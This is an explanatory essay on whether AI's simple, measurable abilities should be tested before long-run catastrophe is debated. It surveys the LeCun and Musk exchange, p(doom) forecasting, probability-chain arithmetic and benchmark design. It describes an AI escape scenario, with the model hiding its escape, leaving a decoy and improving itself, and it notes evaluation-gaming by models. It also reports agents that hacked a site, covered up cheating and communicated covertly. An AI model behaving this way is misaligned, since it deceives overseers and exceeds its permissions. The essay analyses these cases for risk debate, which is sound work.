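# Should AI Be Tested on Simple Abilities Before Long-Run Catastrophe Is Debated?

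## What is the disagreement about testing first?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) hold the test-first view, which is that researchers should establish the simple, measurable abilities and the limits of existing AI before anyone debates long-run catastrophic scenarios or acts on them. Critics respond with the trend argument, which is that people should use measured rates of improvement, and not only present limits, to decide which future scenarios deserve attention now.

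An exchange on the social network X in November 2026 shows both positions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human intellect, had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered within hours. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that there is still no "level-5" car, one that drives itself in all conditions,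 although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without being taught. One user replied that LeCun reminded them of themselves in 2024, when they mocked ChatGPT because it could not count the letter R in "strawberry".

That retort infers a trend from two points. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described a longer trend in a post the same day. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he started with the AIME, an American mathematics contest that AI had mastered by late 2024, went on to the Riemann proof, and concluded that models would soon automate AI research and improve themselves. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes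 him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But he also attacked the "lazy thinking" that portrays superintelligence as inevitable.

LeCun and Wang could each accept the other's facts, because a proof can be valid even if robots can't load a dishwasher. The simple test also drew objections. NDTV quotes one user who pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another who said that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people. Even a simple test requires some agreement about what counts as practice and what counts as passing.

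### Terms

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. Most models in this dispute are general-purpose, meaning they can perform a wide variety of tasks. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that works through a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. A system can do very well on one benchmark and badly on another that seems easier. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from over 30 countries, that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects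 in an image.

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. For example, a model may be able to find a flaw in a bank's software but never look for one unless asked. LeCun's driving challenge concerns capability. He also argues that the urge to dominate belongs to social animals and that engineers have little reason to build it into machines. That argument concerns propensity, so a driving test can't support or refute it.

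A catastrophic scenario is a description of events in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how each step towards such an outcome might occur or fail, and distinguishes three endpoints. In the first, all humans die. In the second, people may survive, but civilisation permanently loses the capacity for a viable future. In the third, humanity permanently loses its influence over civilisation's course, possibly in material comfort and without any sudden disaster.

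Many participants sum up their view as a single probability of doom. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) gives 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and close to zero for LeCun. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun professed "zero concerns" about extinction in the public dispute that autumn. Such figures are hard to compare. Amodei's range covers "very dark" scenarios and has no date, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two estimates may differ because they assume different time spans, endpoints or safeguards.

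### Three claims that share a slogan

"Test first" can be advice about how to order research. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the need to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI. LeCun replied that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* records another exchange, in which he compared debate without a "semi credible design" to discussing the sex of angels. On this view, nobody can usefully study how to control a machine that nobody can describe. That argument alone does not settle how large the danger is. LeCun went further in the same exchange, writing that at worst people will fail to make such systems safe and so will not deploy them. The transcript's compiler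 objected that this puts the risk at zero. LeCun's claim also rests on a prediction about how companies and governments behave, which no test of a machine's abilities can support.

The slogan can also be about where attention and money should go. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, has argued that talk of aligning human-level AI with human aims distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) compares his argument with one from the economist Paul Krugman, who held that current automation is no different in kind from past shifts. The paper's software first flagged the two conclusions as incompatible, then found no premise on which they conflicted, because Krugman was talking about what is happening to jobs and Ng about which problems deserve attention. A fact about what AI can do will not by itself settle Ng's question, which is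 how to divide limited effort.

Lastly, people use the slogan to argue against binding rules on a danger until tests show that the danger is real. LeCun's position leans this way. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports that he wants to regulate concrete applications rather than research, and that he fears bad regulation above all. Amodei, by contrast, wants a coordinated slowdown and strict government control of the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the evidence dilemma: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

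A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to the first, since they want researchers to measure observable intermediate steps instead of asking directly for the probability of extinction. Yet they also propose limits on what AI systems may do and access, so they would not delay protection until the full chain of evidence is available. A government could do the opposite, funding scenario research generously but refusing to bind companies until a test shows a dangerous ability. A trade union might share Ng's priorities without having an opinion on the comparison between AI and cats.

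The trend argument is stronger against some of the three claims than others. Researchers can change the order of their questions quickly, and can test and speculate at the same time, so the advice about inquiry has few drawbacks even if progress is fast. But a law that waits for a test result may come into force after the ability has spread. So it matters which claim someone is defending, and people seldom make that clear in public debate.

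### One scenario, taken apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, described on the Lex Fridman podcast how humans could lose control of AI. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument starts from the fact that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. A system becomes aware of its surroundings, decompiles code, finds security flaws and escapes. It prefers this to asking people for help, because asking is slow and might alert them. It hides its escape and leaves a decoy behind. On a less closely watched computing cluster, it improves itself until it is intelligent enough to kill everyone.

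The chain mixes different kinds of premises. Finding security flaws is a capability, preferring to break out rather than ask is a propensity, and the internet connection is a choice that the developers made and could reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as conditions for this kind of autonomous catastrophe. Access and safeguards depend on people and institutions, so a test of the model alone will miss them.

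The same paper distinguishes three levels of evidence: observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations, and existential outcomes, where the transitions remain speculative. It does not apply these levels to Yudkowsky's story. Based on the observations that Bengio and colleagues collected, the story's four main abilities can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Ability | Observed | Extrapolated | Speculative |
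|---|---|---|---|
| Long planning | Agents complete software tasks of many steps | An agent pursues a covert plan for weeks while people try to stop it | Its plans defeat every human response |
| Acting unnoticed | Models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations | A model hides an escape from operators who are looking for one | Nobody notices until no remedy is left |
| Gaining resources | Attackers use AI tools in real cyber operations | An agent seizes computers for its own use and keeps them | It commands enough to overpower humanity |
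| Improving AI | Models write working code, a large part of AI research | Models run the whole research cycle | Improvement continues without limit, out of human sight |

The entries in the first column go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and agents have since completed much longer ones. The entries also prove less than they may seem to. A criminal's use of an AI tool shows that the tool has some skill at intrusion, but not what an agent would attempt unprompted.

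Strong evidence in the first column does not carry over to the last. Sienicki and Sienicki say each transition needs its own argument, and extinction needs an especially demanding one. People live far apart, in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

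Some of LeCun's simple challenges are more relevant to Yudkowsky's scenario than others. LeCun has long used household examples. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he contrasts systems that pass the bar exam with a ten-year-old who learns in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't require an AI to do these chores. But according to Slashdot, LeCun credits cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning, and an escaping system would need at least the last three.

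### Where the arguments part

Truong and colleagues tried to find where disagreements about AI risk begin. Their study, first published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each speaker's argument into premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and made the final decision. Each premise was classed as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. The same models then paired optimists with pessimists, listed the premises on which each pair disagreed, and marked as a "root" any disagreement that did not depend on another.

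On existential risk, 7,526 pairs disagreed. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, against the 28.6% expected if disagreements followed the mix of premises in the arguments. Forecasts made up 25.7%, against an expected 10.7%. Facts made up 19.0%, about half the expected 38.6%, and value judgements 11.1%. So the two sides seldom disagree about what AI can do today, which is what supporters of testing first want to establish before anything else. A test result would narrow the dispute mainly where it bears on a causal claim or a forecast.

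These figures describe podcast guests, many of them prominent, who were not randomly sampled. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking the extraction, not the later sorting of disagreements. The paper also cites a separate project in which opposing experts debated one another for months. That project also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict.

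LeCun's demand for tests depends partly on a forecast. The study pairs him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Four of their seven disagreements stem from whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. LeCun expects systems as smart as a cat first, then smarter ones, with new guardrails at each stage. If he is right, waiting does little harm. But in November 2026 a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could match a child, which does not fit this forecast well. He can answer that he never meant theorem proving when he spoke of intelligence, but then a system as smart as a cat would give little warning of what a theorem-proving machine might do.

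Truong and colleagues got a different result when they compared Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. Andreessen argued that claims of existential risk offer no testable hypotheses and therefore amount to religious speculation. He also called them contradictory, because they imagine an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it. The researchers traced the disagreement to whether the arguments have testable content and whether the escape story is coherent. The disputes over what an escaped system would do and what counts as science follow from those two questions. Truong and colleagues interpret this apparent disagreement about the future as partly a disagreement about which claims are admissible as evidence.

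Their totals cannot show how common this kind of dispute is, because none of the five types of premise is specifically for disputes about evidence. The models classified Andreessen's first root as "factual", for example. The authors acknowledge this limitation.

His charge fails against the first steps of Yudkowsky's chain, because an experiment can test whether a model can decompile a program and find a security flaw in it. The charge has more force against the last step because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, human extinction cannot be the endpoint of a controlled experiment. They propose that researchers measure the earlier steps instead, such as the chance that overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still respond.

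## Why test present abilities before debating catastrophe?

Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison for the test-first view. In 2015, according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil, just as he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he said there that he did expect robots to take people's jobs. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Stanford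 Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted him as seeing no clear path to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years.

In making the comparison, Ng concedes that the danger could one day be real. Its force comes from the danger's distance and from an unstated assumption that people would have time to respond after the landing. They would on Mars, where a colony would take generations to fill, but anyone with a program's files and enough computers can copy it almost at once. Ng has not changed his mind much. He later headed his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* with a reference to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". But the comparison was easier to accept in 2015 than it is now, and supporters of testing first have since offered more exact reasons, including four arguments that recur.

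### The missing ability

The simplest one has two premises.

1. The scenario requires ability A.
2. System X lacks A.
3. Therefore X cannot carry out the scenario.

If an escape requires long-range planning, a model that cannot plan will not escape that way. LeCun reasons like this when he compares AI with cats. So does *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. The essay identifies three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the climate or habitat. It argues that AI "as it stands" does none of these. People supply its energy, chips and networks, and it can't hunt anyone. To do without people, an AI system would first need a fully automated economy, from mining to chip-making, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software.

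The conclusion is about X, though, and X is usually the system on the market today. To conclude that nobody need prepare for the scenario, one must also assume that no successor to X will gain A before people are ready for it. That assumption is a forecast, which a test of X cannot establish. The blogger Scott Alexander presses this point against the psychologist Steven Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He recalls that critics pointed out in 2022 that the language model GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two, and that its successor could.

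How much warning people need depends on how long their defences take to build. In December 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued in *AI biosecurity*, published on Noahpinion, that planners should consider what AI will be able to do by the time society has a working defence against engineered diseases. If that defence takes five years to build, a test that shows no dangerous ability today is reassuring only if the ability is more than five years away. Experts can badly misjudge how far away an ability is. Smith mentions that in October the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that AI proved it a few weeks later.

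The premise that the scenario needs A can also be wrong. In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) counts his arguments from that time among those that come to mind first and already have well-known answers.

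An essay in the Breakthrough Journal of November 2026 helps show what is wrong with making wants a requirement. It was written by two people who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, and who give little credence to the idea of an AI with motives of its own. They discuss a July 2026 incident in which agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Yet the agents communicated covertly through message boards, broke instructions, got into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The essay attributes this to training that rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected, and to OpenAI's deliberate decision to switch off its usual safeguards. If that is right, a system can deceive and break in without wanting anything in the human sense, and a test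 for wants would test the wrong ability.

Richards and colleagues try to extend their argument to future systems. They say that the road to an automated economy is long and that people can intervene at each major step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as a formal argument with five checkpoints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, deny the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down.

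Swoboda and colleagues doubt the last four checkpoints because those come after the superintelligence exists. Such a system would far exceed people in planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, obtain weapons by hacking and store copies of itself in many places. Part of this reply is true by definition, and it applies less to a system that is dangerous but not superintelligent. Their doubt about the first checkpoint is more practical. To stop before building the system, people would have to recognise that they were about to build it, and then cooperate. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and no leading lab joined when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

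### Claims that nothing could refute

Another argument concerns what kind of claim deserves a hearing at all.

1. A claim can guide action only if some observation could count against it.
2. No observation could count against the claim that AI will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore that claim cannot guide action.

Andreessen's charge of religious speculation was a short version of this argument. Three founders of the AI company Mechanize make a longer one in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book's thesis is that present training methods will give future AI alien preferences, and that such an AI, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask that this theory predict something about earlier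 systems, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They complain that when models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model with hidden aims could behave well too, reasoning that would equally justify suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies the same objection to the single probability of doom, or p(doom). If someone puts it at 30%, neither a good outcome nor a bad one would show that the estimate was mistaken, because it allows for both. The essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's burials.

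As with Andreessen's charge, the best reply is that parts of the scenario are testable, and the Cosmos Institute's essay recommends working on those. Researchers can predict that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour, or that models above some level of ability will resist correction, and then test those predictions. Barnett and colleagues come close to conceding this. They argue that people rarely if ever catch AI models plotting murder, although millions use them every day, and that the misbehaviour on record looks human rather than alien. If those observations count against the theory, it is at least partly testable, and the second premise is too strong.

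Barnett and colleagues face a similar demand to support their own optimism. They expect people to keep making AI safer by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That record is real evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares have nothing comparable, but it comes from systems too weak to resist being fixed. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still correct mistakes. That prediction is plausible, but it concerns systems that nobody has built.

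The first premise also needs care, because people have sensibly acted on a doomsday claim they could not test directly. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. The first bomb test went ahead in 1945. The physicists had found a step on which the whole disaster depended, and they had equations for it. AI researchers can look for such steps, but they have no comparable equations for how a more capable model will behave.

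A team at RAND, an American research organisation, found another way to make the claim refutable, which one member described in Scientific American. The team members were sceptical of AI and doubted that probability forecasts helped policymakers, so they began with a hypothesis that could fail. It was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out. One sound scenario would refute this. The method can show whether a route to extinction is physically possible, but not how likely it is.

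### Errors that grow with distance

Even a refutable claim may be too uncertain to use.

1. Errors in a forecast multiply as it reaches further ahead.
2. The catastrophic scenarios lie several unprecedented developments ahead.
3. Therefore forecasts of them are too unreliable to plan around.

Richards and colleagues write that the unknowns "grow exponentially" with distance into the future. Suppose some measure of AI's ability at least doubles and at most quadruples each year. After one year, the highest forecast is twice the lowest. After five years, it is 32 times the lowest, even though the uncertainty about each year's growth is the same. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor limit how far ahead they look for a similar reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have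 been useful to imagine an industrial society but futile to predict computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made the most detailed case against putting probabilities on extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they identify three ways a forecaster could try to justify such a number to a sceptic and reject all of them.

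The inductive method starts from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, the proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

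The deductive method starts from a trusted model of how the world works. It works for asteroids, with some help from induction. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can calculate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, nothing about loss of control follows from that.

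That leaves subjective estimates, which rely on a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, was 0.38%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who infers from such a spread that the predictions "are not saying much about the world".

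A forecaster can have a good record and still greatly exaggerate the risk of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show this. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times too high. This error barely affects G's score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below G's floor, and most of those events don't happen, so both forecasters look right. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F outscore G with the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities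 are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the newer estimates of this risk were no more rigorous.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project that tries to get round the lack of past cases by having AI forecasters predict losses of many sizes, from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may reveal something about the larger ones, as small asteroids do about large ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. However, the blogger titotal, writing before this project, argued in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths from AI are too few to give a good trend line, and that any such line would describe present technology, not the future kind that worries people.

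Narayanan and Kapoor seem largely right about the numbers, but what follows is less clear, because declining to estimate a risk doesn't excuse anyone from deciding what to do about it. If a safeguard costs 1 unit and would fully prevent a loss of 1,000, a government that weighs expected costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the probability of the loss were below one in a thousand, even if nobody writes the figure down. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that explicit probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. A reader of the 2024 essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

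Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a state must justify limiting people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the limits. That is a principle about legitimate government, and a person can reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting. Their better answer, which Richards and colleagues share, is that calculations like the one about the safeguard give unreasonable results when the loss has no upper limit. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any safeguard, however burdensome, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. The reply from implied choices therefore works only for someone willing to put a finite value on the loss.

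The argument from uncertainty also does not fully support the test-first view. It is a reason not to rely on a number, but people can discuss a scenario without giving it one. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered what form that power would take in the 1980s and 1990s, when much of it went into laptops and game consoles. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, and Harford suggests that they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

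### Long chains and separate routes

The last argument is arithmetical.

1. The catastrophe happens only if every step in a chain happens.
2. Each step is uncertain.
3. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps.
4. Therefore a long chain is improbable, even if each step is likely.

If a story depends on five steps, each with a 0.7 chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 0.17 chance of being true. A listener who finds every step believable may wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely. Barnett and colleagues object more generally to the "long chains of abstract reasoning" in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. People who take the danger seriously use chains too. In *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?*, the podcaster Liron Shapira presents the case for doom as a railway line with eleven stops, each a possible reason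 to get off. A passenger with a 0.9 chance of staying on at every stop has a 0.31 chance of reaching the end. If the chance at each stop is 0.7, the chance of reaching the end is 0.02. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest entry, Alex Bates multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities and estimated about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from AI beyond human control.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. People often judge each step separately instead, but the steps in AI scenarios tend to go together. A system that can plan for weeks is probably also better at hiding and at acquiring resources. If five steps each have a probability of 0.7 on their own, the probability that all five happen could be as high as 0.7 if they all depend on the same underlying fact, or as low as zero if some combinations of steps rule out others.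 The result also depends on how many steps the scenario is divided into, which is partly a matter of presentation. If a sceptic splits five steps into ten, anyone who keeps answering 0.7 out of habit will see the total drop from 0.17 to under 0.03 without having learned anything new about AI.

A more serious difficulty is that a chain describes only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two broad kinds in the literature, accidents or misuse (such as a small group making a biological weapon with AI's help) and AI that pursues goals of its own. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with five steps that have a probability of 0.7. Each route fails with a probability of about 0.83, so all three fail with a probability of 0.83³, or about 0.58. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is therefore about 0.42, compared with 0.17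 for a single route, even though the probability of each step is the same.

Independence matters here too, but it now has the opposite effect. If all three routes begin with the same step, failure at that step blocks all of them. The table shows how the result changes as the routes share more steps, with each step still having a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it.

| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe |
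|---|---|
| One route of five steps | 0.17 |
| Three routes that share their first four steps | 0.23 |
| Three routes that share only their first step | 0.39 |
| Three fully independent routes | 0.42 |

The 0.7 is invented, so none of these numbers is an estimate of the actual danger. They do show that counting the steps in one story is only part of estimating it. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Sean Herrington and fellow participants in a 2026 research programme, sets out the threats as a branching tree. Users enter their own probability for each pathway and can see how much the total moves when they change an assumption.

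The Breakthrough Journal essay asks for something close to this, although it is sceptical of talk about p(doom). It draws on its writers' experience with environmental alarms, which taught them to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that sound precise. The essay predicts that most new risks will resemble old ones and that the remedies will be less sweeping than either side supposes. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

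The essay applies this scrutiny to the RAND study. The RAND team ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but considered extinction through a heated climate plausible because an AI might secretly produce potent greenhouse gases on a vast scale. The essay objects that an AI able to take over that much industry unnoticed might also be able to build more warheads. If it could, the nuclear route is open again, and if it could not, the climate route looks doubtful too. Both routes depend on whether an AI could secretly control factories, so combining their probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong total.

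## What can a very simple test show about an AI system?

The argument from a missing ability works only if someone can show that a system lacks the ability, and one mistake isn't enough to show that. The question may be unclear, the answer key may be wrong, or the system may get the same question right nine times out of ten. A simplest-form test is meant to rule out these explanations. It is the smallest task that still requires the ability, with everything else that could cause failure removed.

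*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) built such a test around a penalty shoot-out. Two teams take five shots each, a short commentary reports every hit and miss, and the model has to name the winner. The researchers then changed a rule, so that a miss earned the point or the lowest score won. A person only has to count to five in either version. A model that passes the ordinary version but fails the altered one can evidently count, but has trouble following a rule that contradicts what it has learned about football. The tested models, all old by now, each judged 100 games under each rule. Most got around 90% right, and two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, got all of them right.

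An AI system may fail a very simple test because the prompt is confusing, even though it has the ability being tested. It may also pass without having the ability, because the wording gives the answer away. Anyone who wants to prove that AI can't do something should worry most about the first error, because it would support their conclusion even if that conclusion were false.

### Building the test

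Designers start by isolating the ability, ruling out other ways to fail or succeed. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task from a children's intelligence test. The model must count the boxes or cans in a picture of a stack, including hidden ones needed to hold up the visible ones. A wrong total could mean that the model can't tell where one box ends and the next begins, or that it can't work out what is hidden. So the researchers also asked nine smaller questions about the same pictures, such as how many columns there are. In some pictures, they gave every object its own colour to make the objects easy to tell apart. The accuracy of three leading models rose only from about 15% to about 23%, so trouble telling objects apart explains only part of the failure.

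Ruling out other ways to succeed takes different checks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, tries each question without its picture and rewrites or drops any that can be answered from the wording alone. Multiple-choice options can also give answers away. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 670 atmospheric-science problems in two forms, one with four options to pick from and one that required writing a program to compute the answer. Scores were 12 to 39 percentage points higher with options, even after a correction for lucky guesses. When their computed value was far off and not among the options, some models chose the nearest option.

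A test of simple abilities needs a human baseline, because "simple" means easy for people. In Spatial-IQ, people counted the objects correctly 82.1% of the time, and the best model 17.7%. But people got 95.5% on stacks of four to eight objects and only 69.1% on stacks of 26 or more, so only the small stacks are really simple. The models together got 31.5% on those. People scored about 46% on a companion task, comparing two views of a stack from different angles, so a model's failure there is weak evidence about its elementary abilities. The comparison also slightly favored the people, who were professional annotators at the chip company NVIDIA. Unlike the models, they answered three practice questions and saw the solutions before each batch.

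To rule out unclear prompts, Rim and colleagues began with cases that nobody should get wrong: a single object, two stacked objects, and a cube of eight. If a leading model missed one, they treated the miss as a defect in the prompt. The leading models that answer in text passed, and all the annotators passed at the first attempt, so the later failures probably didn't come from misunderstanding a word such as "column". But if a model really could not count two boxes, researchers who followed this rule would keep rewriting a prompt that was already clear. The check also missed a mistake in one multiple-choice task, where the instructions given to the models referred to the wrong picture.

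The answer key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have been marked wrong on those 16.

Ran and colleagues use a stricter procedure for judging failures. They wrote a benchmark of 436 textbook problems in environmental science, selected the ones that models failed most often, and counted a failure as evidence of a limit only if it passed three checks.

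1. The correct values do not appear in the model's output in a different order, with a different sign or in different units.
2. Someone can derive the official answer independently, or several leading models arrive at it.
3. The disagreement does not come from a reasonable alternative reading of the question, or from published formulas that differ slightly.

Only three problems remained. Sixteen model configurations had tried each problem three times, and 8, 9 and 12 of the 48 attempts per problem succeeded. So even the best-documented failures in the study included some correct answers. On one problem, 27 attempts produced the same wrong value, so a majority vote among the models would have chosen the wrong answer.

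Researchers learn more from a failure if they predicted the model's wrong answer beforehand. Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method no longer applied, and recorded the answer a model would get by using that method anyway. On the clearest of these traps, seven of nine model configurations gave exactly the predicted wrong answer. The weakest configuration fell for 36% of the traps whose original version it could solve, and the strongest for 3%. The 3% makes the strongest configuration look somewhat better than it is, because the team kept only traps that a leading model could solve.

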